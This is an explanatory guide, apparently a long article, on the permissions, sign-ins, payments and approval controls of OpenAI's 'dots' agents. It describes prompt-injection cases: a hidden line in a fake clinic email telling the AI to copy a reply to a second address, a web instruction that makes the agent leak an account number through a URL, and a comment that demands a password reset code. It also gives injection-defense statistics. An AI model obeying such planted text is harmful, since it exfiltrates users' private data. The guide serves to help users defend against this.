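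According to OpenAI's guidance for administrators, scheduled tasks that start when an email arrives are off in Enterprise and Edu workspaces until an administrator enables them for a role. But dots are on unless an administrator opts out. By default, a member therefore cannot have ChatGPT run a fixed instruction on each new email but may be able to create a dot and ask it to watch the same inbox. New Enterprise and Edu workspaces also start with a selected set of apps enabled. An organization that has reviewed only the setting for email-triggered tasks may therefore have allowed more than it intended.

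Before healthcare organizations use dots, OpenAI directs them to a list of the products and functions eligible for use under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. A feature can be available in a Healthcare workspace without being covered for patient information. For example, OpenAI's improved memory is off there by default, and OpenAI tells users not to enter patient information when using it.

If an app is marked "Disabled by admin", a member can ask the ChatGPT administrator to review the app or its plugin under Plugins in the Admin Console. If the refusal appears on Google's or Microsoft's sign-in screen instead, the member can ask whoever manages that service for the organization, who may be a different administrator.

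## Access to websites, saved passwords, payments and the user's own computer

Many internet providers email only a notice that a new bill is ready, with a link to an account page that requires a password. If the provider has no app that connects to ChatGPT, a dot with access to the mailbox can read the notice, but it has to sign in to the provider's website as the user to read the bill.

ChatGPT's cloud browser can open pages, click buttons and fill in forms. ChatGPT decides when to use it, so the user doesn't have to select it. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* advises using a connected app instead whenever one supports the task. This is good advice because an app connection comes with a list of permissions, and ChatGPT can treat reading and sending differently. A website login usually gives access to nearly everything the account holder can see and do.

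An app connection and a website login also give the dot separate access to the same account. If a user has let the dot sign in to Gmail's website, disconnecting the Gmail app does not remove that access. The app's permission setting presumably doesn't affect the website either.

### Choosing which websites a dot may open

The user controls access to websites under Settings > Cloud browser. OpenAI wrote its instructions for ChatGPT Work, but Xcelcor, which checked the company's help pages on December 3, gives the same settings for dots. There are three:

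- *Always ask:* ChatGPT asks before it opens each new website. This is the default.
- *Auto approve:* ChatGPT reviews the address itself and asks only if the site seems unsafe.
- *Always allow:* ChatGPT may open any website. OpenAI advises against this.

The user can also allow or block individual sites, and these choices override the general setting. With "Always ask", a dot comparing offers from six internet providers overnight could stop at the first provider's site and wait until morning. If the user allows those six sites in advance, the dot can finish the comparison but still has to ask about any other site.

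"Auto approve" is more convenient, but it checks only the site's address. This may catch a site that imitates a bank, but strangers can still post harmful content on a site with a safe address. The apartment listing with hidden instructions, for example, could easily be on a well-known property site.

Some websites block automated browsers, so a dot may be unable to open a page even with the user's permission, although the same page opens normally on the user's laptop. OpenAI gives website operators instructions for admitting the cloud browser, but each operator decides whether to admit it. If a site blocks the dot, the user has to open the page themselves or find the information elsewhere.

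### Signing in with a saved password

According to OpenAI's July instructions, the cloud browser could not sign in to websites when it was introduced. OpenAI added sign-in to ChatGPT Work in late August. This appealed to Voorhees because he was spending far too much time clicking around websites that require a login to look at analytics and other data, he wrote in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*. On December 2, OpenAI let dots use saved logins.

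Saved passwords can come from ChatGPT's own Password Manager, the password manager on an iPhone or Android phone, or 1Password, a separate company's product. Dent (2026) reported in *1Password will let you hand your data security over* that 1Password opened its service to AI agents, including dots, on October 22. 1Password's page for the feature has carried a waitlist, so some customers may not be able to connect it yet.

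For the internet bill, a sign-in would go roughly like this:

1. *The dot asks.* It reaches the provider's sign-in page, pauses and requests a login.
2. *The user checks the address.* This is the moment to notice a misspelled name or an unfamiliar site. 1Password shows the website address with the request.
3. *The user approves or refuses.* In 1Password, they pick the saved login for that site and approve it.
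4. *The user completes any second check.* If the provider sends a security code, the user enters it in the sign-in form, not in the conversation.
5. *The dot continues.* It opens the bill, and it stays signed in afterwards.

A user without a saved login can type their username and password into a secure form that ChatGPT displays. Before the form appears, a second AI model checks the request for signs of phishing, in which a fake site collects people's passwords. The user can preview the sign-in form and inspect the live website. It is unconfirmed whether requests for saved logins go through the same check.

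Sign-in works only on what OpenAI calls "supported websites". Xcelcor found that OpenAI had not published a list of them, so the only way to find out whether a particular provider is supported is to try it.

### What the model can see

OpenAI's promises about passwords depend on where the password comes from.

| Source of the password | What OpenAI says |
|---|---|
| A login approved in 1Password | The AI model is not shown the password |
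| OpenAI's secure form | The username and password go straight to the cloud browser. The model can't see them, and ChatGPT doesn't store them |
| ChatGPT's Password Manager or a phone's password manager | The dot needs the user's approval; what the model sees is unconfirmed |
| A password pasted into the chat or written in a document | The protections do not apply |

The last row is easy to overlook. A user who connects ChatGPT to cloud storage containing a file of passwords may have exposed every password in that file without approving a sign-in.

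A connected mailbox weakens security codes in a similar way, because a dot with access to it could read any codes that websites send by email. An authenticator app on the user's phone is a better choice for any account the dot shouldn't sign in to on its own.

Even if the model can't see the password, it has to read the account's pages to do its work once the dot has signed in. On an internet provider's site, these pages could include the user's address, payment history and past complaints.

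1Password is the easiest option for saved passwords to recommend because OpenAI has described both what the model sees and how to disconnect it. The user opens Settings > Passwords and selects Disconnect next to 1Password. Xcelcor found no help page for ChatGPT's Password Manager and could not explain how to remove a login saved there.

### Signing in is not approval for everything that follows

A user decides separately whether to let a dot open a website and whether to let it sign in. Neither permission is supposed to cover important actions on the site. OpenAI says such actions still need to be reviewed before they happen, even if the user has allowed the site.

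On the provider's website, the difference would look like this:

| What the dot wants to do | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Open the provider's public price list | Access to the website |
| Read the user's bill | Access to the website and a sign-in |
| Switch the user to a cheaper plan | The same, plus the user's confirmation in the conversation |
| Change the account password | The user has to take over and do it |

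OpenAI has designed ChatGPT to ask before taking actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal or account commitment. OpenAI's July instructions included a checklist for these requests: the website, the recipient, the item or date, any change to the price or account, and the action ChatGPT proposes.

Many actions go further than reading a bill but not as far as changing a plan. For example, the dot might open a chat with customer support, switch the account to paperless billing or decline a discount that expires that evening. Whether it asks first depends on the general approval rules and the user's Custom Rules, not on the sign-in.

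Xcelcor reports that OpenAI requires the user to take over for the most sensitive steps, such as changing a password or transferring money. ChatGPT can provide a link that lets the user control the cloud browser from a phone or computer. OpenAI's assurance that passwords stay hidden applies to the secure form, and it is unconfirmed whether the model can see what the user types after taking over. Changing a password in one's own browser is safer.

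### The objection to open sessions

When a user signs in, the website gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the user. Until the session expires, the website accepts the cookie instead of asking for the password again. Each website sets how long its sessions last. A bank may end a session after a few idle minutes, while a shop may keep one open for months.

Notebookcheck, a technology news site, objected to this arrangement in ChatGPT Work before dots existed. It argued that such a cookie is enough to enter the account without the password or the second factor, and that the session sits on a machine the user can't see. On this view, hiding the password protects less than it seems to, because the dot already has access to the account.

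OpenAI in effect replies that other protections remain. ChatGPT is supposed to ask before consequential actions, the user has to perform the most sensitive ones, and the user can end the session at any time. Hiding the password also helps, because a dot that never sees it can't repeat it in a message or try it on another website. A thief with only the cookie usually can't change the password on sites that ask for the old one first.

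But these protections mostly cover actions and do much less to limit reading. If the user approves a sign-in to check December's bill, the dot can return in March and read anything in the account without asking again, provided the session is still open. "Always ask" doesn't prevent this, because it applies to new websites and this one is no longer new. So the objection is right about reading, and for actions, OpenAI's answer depends on ChatGPT's judgment about which ones need confirmation.

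The risk of leaving a session open depends on the account. With an internet provider the risk is modest, and the open session lets the monthly check run unattended. With an email account, a health portal or a bank, keeping the dot out between tasks is worth the inconvenience of signing in again each time. Xcelcor suggests starting with a site where a mistake would do little harm and leaving the bank for later.

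### Ending a session and checking what happened

To sign the dot out of a site, the user opens Settings > Cloud browser, then selects Cookies under Browser data. They can clear the data for one website or all of them. The dot will need a new sign-in the next time a task requires the account.

Clearing the cookie removes the cloud browser's copy. If the user suspects that someone else has obtained the cookie, they should also sign out of all devices through the website, if it offers that option, and then change the password. Disconnecting 1Password stops the dot from getting new logins through it, but probably leaves existing sessions open. If the dot no longer needs the site, the user can also block it in the cloud browser settings as an extra safeguard.

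Users can also review what the dot did while it was signed in through the Activity view, which was added on December 2 and lists current and past work. To open it, users select the dot's avatar at the top of the conversation on the web or in the desktop app, or tap its name or avatar on a phone. Selecting a task shows each step the dot took, according to Xcelcor, which recommends looking once a week. It is unconfirmed whether the record includes every page the dot opened, with times.

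### Paying through ChatGPT Wallet

ChatGPT Wallet is OpenAI's payment feature, developed with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It launched on November 13 for Pro subscribers in the US, who could use it through their dots. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended it to Plus subscribers in the US on December 2. The user also needs a US-issued card from one of the three networks, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). Whether dots in Business or Enterprise workspaces can use Wallet is unconfirmed.

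The user only has to enter a card once. OpenAI has a help article on adding and managing cards, but the exact menu path is unconfirmed. The user should never put the card number in the conversation, because Wallet can't hide it there.

Suppose the internet bill includes a monthly charge for renting a router, and the dot finds one to buy for $89 plus $8 shipping. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) gives the fullest account of what should happen next:

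1. The user reviews the item, the $97 total and the selected card.
2. The user approves the purchase with a security check, such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. This creates a record of what they authorized.
3. The card network issues a payment token, which is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiration date.
4. The shop charges the token, and the charge goes to the user's real card. Neither the shop nor the dot receives the real card details through Wallet.

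OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase. This is stronger than a confirmation in the conversation, because a dot can't supply the user's face or fingerprint. But the check proves only that the user approved the purchase, not that they looked at the total or that a router they're buying will work with their internet connection.

### If the price or the seller changes

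If the router's price rises to $99 before the user approves the purchase, the approval screen should show the new total. It is unconfirmed what happens if the price changes after approval. OpenAI requires a check for every purchase, so a different total ought to need a new check, but it is unclear whether the token works only for the approved amount. This is likely to come up with groceries, because the final price often changes when a shop replaces an out-of-stock item. It is also unclear whether a subscription provider can charge the token again the next month.

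The rules for a change of seller are also unconfirmed. On a large marketplace, several sellers may offer the same router at the same price, with different delivery times and return policies. OpenAI's description of the approval mentions the items, the total and the card but not the seller, although the approval screen may well show it. Until that is clear, the user should check the seller on the website before approving, then compare the order confirmation with what they approved.

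Purchases through Wallet still earn the card's usual rewards and keep its protections for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective product. The shop remains responsible for returns and customer service. It is less clear what happens if the dot picks the wrong router and the user approves it. In a dispute, the record of that approval would help the shop at least as much as the user.

### Purchases that bypass Wallet

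A dot may be able to spend money without Wallet. Many people store a card with the shops they use often, and if the dot is signed in to one of them, the website may let it place an order with that card. OpenAI has designed dots to ask before a payment, so the user should still get a request in the conversation. But there may not be a fingerprint scan, in which case the only protection is the dot recognizing that it is about to buy something. Users can prevent these purchases by removing stored cards from any shop the dot can access.

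Some Wallet purchases will fail even after the user approves them. In *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, Pogorelec (2026) warns that shops' fraud filters may block these purchases, and Steele notes that some retailers and service providers ban AI agents. OpenAI said it started with a limited release partly because websites have to admit agents and payment systems have to recognize their purchases as legitimate.

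OpenAI may not always require users to approve each purchase. Steele reports that the company expects users to delegate more of their purchasing over time. Anyone who relies on the security check should reread the terms when OpenAI changes the feature.

### Files and programs on the user's own computer

A dot can reach files and programs on the user's own computer only if the user grants that access separately, as Voorhees did with his Mac in October. OpenAI's confirmed descriptions of dots cover only the cloud computer, and its December help page refers to a dot's "own computer and the apps you connect". The name of the setting that grants access to the user's machine, the systems it supports and whether the user can limit it to certain folders are all unconfirmed. The summary of Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) in Fortune may confuse readers because it describes dots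 completing tasks "on your computer", which they don't do by default.

Another source of confusion is that ChatGPT can work in three different browsers, with different logins.

| Browser | Where it runs | Which sign-ins it uses | Available to dots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud browser | OpenAI's computers | Its own | Yes |
| Built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app | The user's computer | Its own | Unconfirmed |
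| Chrome, through an OpenAI extension | The user's computer | Those already open in the user's Chrome profile | Unconfirmed |

The Chrome extension, which OpenAI developed for its programming tool Codex, deserves the most caution. According to OpenAI's July instructions, it is for tasks that need the user's existing Chrome profile, including open tabs, cookies and signed-in accounts. A dot that could use the extension might not need to request a login, because the user would already be signed in. Anyone who has installed the extension should find out whether a dot can use it before connecting their computer to one.

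When users take over the cloud browser from a laptop, they control a browser on OpenAI's machine. This doesn't give the dot access to the laptop.

Most household tasks don't require access to the user's computer. If the dot needs last year's internet contract, the user can upload that one file to the conversation without exposing the tax returns in the next folder. Connecting the whole computer makes sense mainly for work that involves many local files or a program installed only there. Even then, a separate user account on the computer, containing only that project's files, would limit what the dot could reach.

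## What a dot does unasked and when it needs approval

A dot that can read a mailbox may also look through it when the user hasn't asked for anything. According to OpenAI's help pages, as summarized in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) the day after the September launch, dots could review connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations, but the research they did unasked was read-only. Under that limit, a dot can find out that a price has dropped but can't claim the difference back without the user.

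To rely on the limit, the user has to know which work counts as unasked and which actions count as reading, and some cases of each are hard to classify.

### What counts as proactive work

Proactive work is work that a dot starts without a new request from the user, after it finds something it judges worth pursuing.

A scheduled check also runs while the user is asleep, but the user has chosen both the action and the date, as when a dot opens the internet bill on the 5th of each month. The user also chooses the tasks that start when something changes in a connected app. In the version OpenAI announced for supported plugins on September 29, the user describes what ChatGPT should follow and what it should do with each matching update.

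A further step in an assigned task isn't proactive work either. Suppose the user asks for a comparison of six internet providers, and one publishes its prices only in a PDF. The dot has to open the PDF to deliver the comparison, even though the user never mentioned it.

| What the dot does | Who chose the goal? | Who chose the moment? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the bill on the 5th, as instructed | The user | The user |
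| Opens a price list during a comparison the user asked for | The user | The dot, within a job already under way |
| Looks for cheaper internet in March, because the user once told it to make sure they aren't overpaying | The user | The dot |
| Notices that the user's new television is now cheaper | The dot | The dot |

Only the last row is fully proactive. The March search belongs to a standing task, so the user chose the goal, perhaps months earlier, and the dot chose when to act on it. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI treats such work as unasked.

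A broad standing task could weaken the read-only limit. "Keep my household costs down" arguably covers claiming a refund, changing the internet contract and canceling a gym membership. If OpenAI counts all of these as assigned work, the read-only limit no longer applies to them, and only the approval rules prevent the dot from going ahead. A user who wants only reports can say so in the task, for example "Tell me when you find a way to cut my household costs, and leave the rest to me."

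### What a dot may do without being asked

OpenAI said in its December announcement that dots "find ways to help before you ask". According to the help page, the user chooses what a dot can do on its own.

Reading is the clearest example of what a dot may do unasked. It may search a connected inbox, look at a calendar or open a web page to see whether anything there could help the user. It can presumably also prepare something on its own cloud computer, such as a spreadsheet comparing offers, because that changes nothing outside its workspace. This fits the September release notes, which describe a dot that brings results back for the user to review.

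A dot may also contact its user unasked, for instance by text. It would be useless if it could never mention what it noticed, although a very strict reading of "read-only" would forbid such messages because they leave the dot's workspace.

In one of the December examples, the dot spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps to rearrange shifts. OpenAI mentions approval in the television example but not in this one, so it is unclear whether the dot stays within the limit. It does if it only suggests a new rota to the organizer. If it edits the shared rota or emails the volunteers, it takes a write action that affects people who may never have heard of dots. A one-line example in an announcement is thin evidence that OpenAI has dropped the limit. An organizer should expect the dot only to suggest changes, but should still write a rule against editing the rota or emailing volunteers.

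### What changed between September and December

OpenAI's help pages may still contain the September wording on read-only research, but this is unconfirmed. The December television example is consistent with that wording, since the dot researches the refund unasked and waits for approval before requesting it.

A dot can certainly reach more than it used to. It gained texting in October, a way to pay in November and saved logins on December 2. The saved logins matter most for proactive work. OpenAI already described secure sign-ins for dots at launch, but approving a saved login takes less effort than typing a password, so users may let their dots into more accounts. If a dot is still signed in to a shop, it can read the user's order history. Whether dots use open sessions for unrequested research is unconfirmed, but a read-only limit alone would not prevent it.

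The rules may well change again. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that the limited launch would help the company and its users learn how people use dots. The Plus release gives OpenAI many more users to learn from.

### Turning proactive work down or off

Pausing the dot is the surest way to stop proactive work, but it also stops everything else, including the monthly bill check. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI offers a switch that turns off only proactive work.

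Without such a switch, the best tool is probably a Custom Rule. For example:

> Work only on tasks I give you. If you find something else that might help me, add one line about it to a list for Friday, and do nothing more until I answer.

The user still hears about the $300, but the dot doesn't spend the week investigating every email that looks interesting. The rule's weakness is that the dot has to read an email before it can decide that the email doesn't concern it. A user who doesn't want a dot to notice certain things has to disconnect the account or end the website session that gives it access to them.

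Turning off texting doesn't make a dot less active. It may keep reviewing the same apps and save its findings for the next conversation. A user who turns off texting because the dot is doing too much can check the Activity view to see whether the work has also stopped.

### How a dot gets from a plan to an action

OpenAI has put several controls between a dot's plan and its actions. Its September safety post lists Custom Rules and then "a separate check before dots act", both under the heading "Clear rules for taking action". Its launch announcement adds "Action review and approvals". These sources suggest the following order, though the software may not follow it exactly.

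1. *OpenAI's fixed rules.* Some actions need the user whatever the user's preferences are. A payment through ChatGPT Wallet is one.
2. *The user's Custom Rules.* For other actions, the user can tell the dot to go ahead, to ask first or not to act at all.
3. *The action check.* A separate automated review examines the action before the dot takes it.
4. *The request for approval.* If one of the earlier layers calls for the user's consent, the dot asks and waits.

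Suppose a woman shares the care of her mother with her sister Ana and has written this Custom Rule: "You may email Ana about Mom's appointments without asking." The clinic moves an appointment to Thursday, and the dot prepares an email to Ana. The fixed rules probably don't forbid an ordinary email, and the Custom Rule allows this one. If the action check finds nothing wrong, the dot can send it without asking for approval, unless the mailbox's permission setting requires it.

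Now suppose the clinic's email is fake and contains a hidden line telling any AI to copy its reply to a second address. If the dot obeys, the Custom Rule no longer covers the reply, because the rule names only Ana. A dot that has just followed a hidden instruction may not detect this. The action check gives OpenAI's system a second chance to catch the extra recipient and either stop the reply or ask the user.

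The main reason for a separate check is that a misled dot judges its own plan using the same text that misled it. A reviewer that hasn't made the same mistake can compare the plan with what the user asked for.

How much protection this gives depends on what the reviewer is given. If it gets the clinic's whole email, the hidden line could mislead it too. If it gets only the outgoing message, that may not show whether the second address belongs to another relative. How OpenAI balances these two risks is unconfirmed, as is whether the check covers read actions.

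### Which actions always need approval

OpenAI says in the safety post that it aims to "keep important decisions in your hands". Its rules for particular features give a rough idea of which decisions those are.

| Action | Can the user authorize it in advance? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pay through Wallet | No, every purchase needs a security check | OpenAI's text |
| Change a password or transfer money | No, the user has to take over | OpenAI's rule, as Xcelcor reports it |
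| Sign in with a saved login | Not the first time, but the approval lasts until the session ends | OpenAI's text, as Xcelcor reports it |
| Request a refund | Unconfirmed; the dot asks in the television example | OpenAI's text for the example only |
| Cancel a contract or accept legal terms on a website | Probably not | Inference from OpenAI's rules for the cloud browser |
| Send an email | Probably, if Custom Rules and the app's permission both allow it | Inference from OpenAI's rules for connected apps |
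| Search a connected mailbox | Probably, by allowing read actions | Inference from the same rules |

The inferences rest on rules that OpenAI wrote for ChatGPT in general, and OpenAI may treat dots more strictly. Its index of help articles lists "Dots privacy, security, and safety FAQs", which covers when a dot needs approval. That FAQ is worth checking before relying on any of the uncertain rows, especially for an action that is hard to undo.

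A Custom Rule can almost certainly make a dot more cautious than OpenAI requires, but it probably can't make a dot less cautious where OpenAI has a fixed rule. For example, "You may buy groceries without asking" should not remove the fingerprint scan from a Wallet purchase. The rule might still let the dot fill a basket and reach the payment step without asking, so the user would first hear about the order at checkout.

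### When a rule is ambiguous

OpenAI's safety post begins with a section called "A model built to understand what you mean". Custom Rules depend on that ability because users write them in ordinary language, which leaves gaps.

| Rule | A case it leaves open | A clearer version |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't contact anyone without asking." | A form on a provider's website that requests a quote and a phone number | "Ask before sending anything to a person or company, including web forms and support chats." |
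| "You can answer routine emails." | The landlord's yearly question about renewing the lease | "You may accept or decline meeting times by email. Ask before sending any other reply." |
| "Don't spend more than $50 without asking." | A free trial that turns into a $20 monthly subscription | "Ask before any purchase, subscription or free trial." |

In each case, the dot could follow the first version exactly and still do something the user would have refused. For example, the trial is free on the day the dot signs up but costs $240 over a year. The clearer versions name the action, so they depend less on the dot's judgment of what is routine or expensive.

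Rules can also conflict. For example, "You may move my appointments" allows a dot to email a dentist to move an appointment, but "Ask before contacting anyone" means it needs approval first. How a dot resolves this is unconfirmed.

xAI's help page *Approvals, security, and privacy* gives a definite answer for Grok Bot, a competing agent that also works on a cloud computer. Users sort their rules into "Ask first" and "Allow automatically", and if both kinds match an action, the "Ask first" rule applies. An action that matches only an "Allow automatically" rule must still pass an automated review.

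A dot's user can write a similar priority into Custom Rules: "If two rules conflict, or you aren't sure whether a rule applies, ask me first." This helps only when the dot detects the conflict, but it is still worth including because the user otherwise relies on a default they don't know.

### When the user does not answer

Dots work at hours when nobody is there to approve anything. It is unconfirmed how long a dot waits for an answer, whether it sends a reminder and whether the request expires. The nearest guide is OpenAI's August rule for scheduled tasks in ChatGPT Work, under which a step that needs consent waits until the user has looked at it. Dots probably do the same. No reply should never count as approval, since OpenAI describes approval as something the user gives.

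In Grok Bot, an approval request waits if it comes up in a chat the user is taking part in. If the work started without the user, for instance on a schedule, the request expires after about 10 minutes and the action does not run. The user then has to ask the bot to try again.

Each approach has a drawback. A Grok Bot request made at 2 a.m. expires by 2:10, so many of the night's tasks may be left undone. A request that waits can still be approved in the morning, but the facts behind it may have changed. The sale price may be gone, or the user may have already dealt with the matter by phone. Someone who approves an old request without checking could send a shop a claim based on yesterday's price.

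A user can give a dot an instruction for late approvals: "If I approve something more than a day after you asked, check that the facts are still the same before you act." If a task has a deadline, the request for approval should include the date.

An expired Grok Bot request may also include the option "Always allow this in the future", which saves a new rule without running the old action. This is convenient for someone who keeps missing harmless requests, but it is a bad time to make a lasting decision, because a person who has just found five expired requests mainly wants fewer of them. The "Always allow" button that ChatGPT shows for some connected apps can likewise tempt people to grant lasting permission just to avoid more requests.

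### The television that became $300 cheaper

In the television example from OpenAI's December announcement, the dot spots the lower price and checks the price-match policy by itself, but starts the refund request only "once you approve".

Suppose the user paid $1,100 on November 14, and the same shop sells the television for $800 on December 4. The shop refunds the difference if the price falls within 30 days, so the user has until December 14 to claim it.

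| Step | Permission it uses | Read or write? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the receipt | Access to the mailbox, with reading allowed | Read | Inference; the example begins with the lower price |
| Check today's price | Access to the shop's website | Read | The step is OpenAI's; the permission is an inference |
| Read the price-match policy | Access to the same website | Read | The step is OpenAI's; the permission is an inference |
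| Ask the user | None beyond the conversation, or texting if it is on | Neither | OpenAI requires the approval; how the dot asks is an inference |
| Start the refund request | The user's approval, plus permission to send email or a sign-in at the shop | Write | The approval is OpenAI's; the rest is an inference |

The dot can't notice a lower price unless it knows what the user paid. It may have read the receipt in the user's email, or the user may have mentioned the purchase in a chat. If it read the receipt, the user gained the $300 by giving the dot general access to the mailbox, since nobody told it to look for receipts.

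If the website setting is "Always ask", the dot may interrupt its work early to ask the user about the shop's website, before telling them anything about a refund. A good request would include the reason, and a user who sees none should ask for it.

The important request comes later. If it follows OpenAI's checklist for the cloud browser, it might read something like this:

> May I ask the shop to refund $300 on the television you bought on November 14? I would use the form on its website and give your name, order number and receipt. The money would go back to the card you paid with. The deadline is December 14.

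The user can then open the receipt and the shop's page to check that both show the same model. The $800 television might be refurbished or offered by another seller on the same website, and many price-match policies exclude both. Even if the dot's mistake is unintentional, the claim goes out in the user's name.

If the shop's form requires an account, the dot also has to ask for a sign-in, separately from the refund.

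The approval covers starting the request, but it shouldn't cover everything that may follow. The shop might offer $300 in store credit, or tell the user to return the television and buy it again at the lower price. Accepting either would be a new commitment, so under OpenAI's general rule the dot should ask again. The user can make this more certain by adding a condition to the approval, such as "Yes, but accept only a refund to my card. Ask me about any other offer."

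If the user had instead said on November 14, "If the price of this television falls within 30 days, claim the difference," the refund request would be a further step in an assigned task, and none of the work would be proactive. It is unconfirmed whether the dot could treat that instruction as advance approval. Since a refund involves money and a message to a company, the user should be ready for the dot to ask for approval anyway, and should not assume that it has claimed the refund just because they told it to.

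### Hard cases for the read-only limit

Some actions, such as looking up a price, only retrieve information, while others, such as requesting a refund, change something outside the dot's workspace. Many ordinary actions are harder to classify. The answers below are inferences from this distinction, except where OpenAI's text settles the point.

A dot may need approval for **saving a draft**, depending on where it saves it. A reply that stays on the dot's cloud computer changes nothing outside the workspace, so a dot could write it unasked. Saving the same reply in the user's Gmail drafts is a write action because it changes the mailbox, even though nobody has received anything. In a shared customer-service mailbox, for example, a colleague might find the draft, assume someone has approved it and send it. A user who wants replies ready in the morning can allow this with a rule such as "You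 may save drafts in my personal mailbox, but never send them."

**Putting an item in a basket** is also a write action, because it changes what the shop's website stores. This is true even though OpenAI requires approval for the later payment. Adding the item usually does little harm. But a basket in a signed-in account may appear on every device that uses the account, and another member of the household could check out without noticing the extra item. On a ticket site, a basket may hold a seat for several minutes and keep other buyers from getting it.

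**Opening a link that confirms something** is harder for the dot to recognize as a write action. A clinic's email may contain a link that confirms an appointment as soon as the page opens, and newsletters often have links that unsubscribe the reader in the same way. A browser opens these links just as it opens a news article, so the dot may not discover that it has changed something until it reads "Thank you, your appointment is confirmed."

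The words around the link usually give a warning, which a careful model should notice. The website permission helps little if the user has already allowed the clinic's site. A specific rule is better: "Don't open links in emails that confirm, cancel, accept or unsubscribe. Tell me about them instead."

**Typing private details into a search box** counts as reading under the definition, and it may be the most serious of the four. Suppose the dot finds a diagnosis in a hospital letter and searches for specialists near the user's home. The search changes nothing in the user's accounts, but it gives the search company the diagnosis and the neighborhood, and the user can't take them back. Even an unfinished search can reveal something, because many websites send each character to their servers as the visitor types so they can suggest results.

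OpenAI lets ChatGPT use information from connected apps in web searches, and the same is probably true of a dot doing proactive research. A read-only limit restricts what a dot can change much more than what it can disclose.

An attacker could exploit this gap by hiding an instruction on a web page. The instruction might tell the dot to open an address on the attacker's website with the user's account number added at the end. Opening a page is a read action, but the attacker would receive the whole address, including the account number.

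A Custom Rule against using health, financial or account details in searches should reduce accidental disclosure. "Always ask" for new websites protects better against the attacker's address, because the dot has to stop and ask before it opens the page. The user can then question why a search for a television refund needs an unfamiliar website.

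## Do these permissions let the user oversee the dot?

The permissions give users good oversight of some actions and poor oversight of others. Users have the most control over purchases through ChatGPT Wallet and the least over what a dot reads or types into a search engine. OpenAI claimed more in its launch announcement, where it put safeguards, permissions and approvals under the heading "You're always in control".

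As an argument, that claim has four premises:

1. The user can set suitable limits in advance.
2. The system recognizes when an action would cross those limits.
3. When the system asks for approval, the user decides with enough information and attention.
4. The user can find and correct mistakes afterwards.

The first three work in sequence, because users can refuse only actions the system sends them for approval. As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 actions that a user would refuse if they understood them. The user's limits cover 90% of these, the system recognizes 97% of those covered, and the user refuses 90% of the resulting requests. Each rate seems high, but together they stop 786 of the actions and let 214 through. A real system could do better, because the action check might catch some that the user's limits missed. The user would have to find and correct the rest afterwards.

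The limits, the recognition and the user's decision don't all have to work before every action. If a dot enters a dentist appointment on the wrong day, the user can move it. But nobody can unsend a medical letter, so all three have to work before the dot sends one.

### Setting limits in advance

A user can limit a dot in many ways but can't easily foresee what the limits will need to cover. App permissions apply to whole accounts rather than individual tasks, and they accumulate.

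A father might connect his mailbox in January so that his dot can keep track of school events, his calendar in February for dentist appointments, and his cloud storage in March so the dot can find a tax form. Each decision is sensible, but together they let a dot that reads emails from strangers also open his tax returns, a combination he never considered.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for the now-retired agent mode, advises users to enable only the apps needed for the current task. This advice is hard to follow with a dot. In agent mode, the user could connect an app just until the job ended. A dot may have a dozen tasks open at once, some for months, and its access has to cover them all.

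The same page warns against open-ended prompts such as "Check my email and handle everything." Yet OpenAI's December announcement promotes dots as assistants that "take on ongoing responsibilities", which is close to what the company told users of the older product to avoid. Custom Rules and the action check can make broad goals safer by guarding against dangerous actions, but they don't help much with ordinary misjudgments. A dot told to handle everything still has to decide which emails deserve a reply and which the father would rather answer himself.

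Some limits come from defaults that the user may never have examined. In Enterprise workspaces, dots are on until an administrator turns them off, whereas agent mode was off until the owner turned it on. A dot also starts with whatever ChatGPT already remembers about its user. Neither default is unreasonable, but a user who has never opened the settings hasn't really chosen them.

The campaign group Privacy International criticized OpenAI's claim about ChatGPT agent that "you're always in control." The group's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* acknowledges the protections OpenAI had announced, including confirmation before consequential actions, but objects that OpenAI ultimately leaves the tradeoffs to users, who have to decide what information to give the agent. The group also argues that OpenAI should use people's data for training only if they opt in. On personal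 plans at the time, the training setting was on by default.

This criticism concerned an earlier agent, so it doesn't cover Custom Rules or the Activity view. Part of it also applies less to dots, because OpenAI now makes some of the choices itself. For example, users can't waive the security check on a Wallet purchase, even if they trust their dot.

Dots give users less control over memory than Privacy International found in the older product, because users can't delete a dot's individual memories. OpenAI claimed that the older product allowed this, but the group still considered control over stored data a key challenge.

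OpenAI's best limit on the dot is the cautious access to apps and websites it starts with. This protects users well in the first week, but less well after a year of small additions to that access. Every few months, a user can restore some of this protection by identifying which task needs each connected account and disconnecting any account that no task needs.

### Recognizing an action that crosses a limit

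Even if the father has written good rules, they depend on software to detect when an action falls under them, and an attacker may be trying to prevent that.

OpenAI says its defenses against prompt injection "do not eliminate" the risk, as quoted by Xcelcor. In an example from the ChatGPT agent page, an agent is using someone's calendar and emails to choose a restaurant when it reads a malicious website comment, which contains instructions to send a password reset code from Gmail to the attacker. The agent has good reason to read both the emails and the website, and the attack uses instructions on the website to get data from the emails.

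*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI released in October for GPT-6 Sol, a relative of the model that dots used at launch. The model scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injection, in which the attacker's instructions are part of the conversation, and 97.13% against indirect injection, in which the instructions arrive in material that the model reads. The lower figure matters more for dots, because a stranger can easily email a dot's owner but normally can't type into the owner's conversation with it.

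If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, about 1 in 35 succeeded. An attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the probability that at least one of *n* attacks succeeds would be 1 − 0.9713ⁿ, which is 25% for 10 emails and just over 50% for 24.

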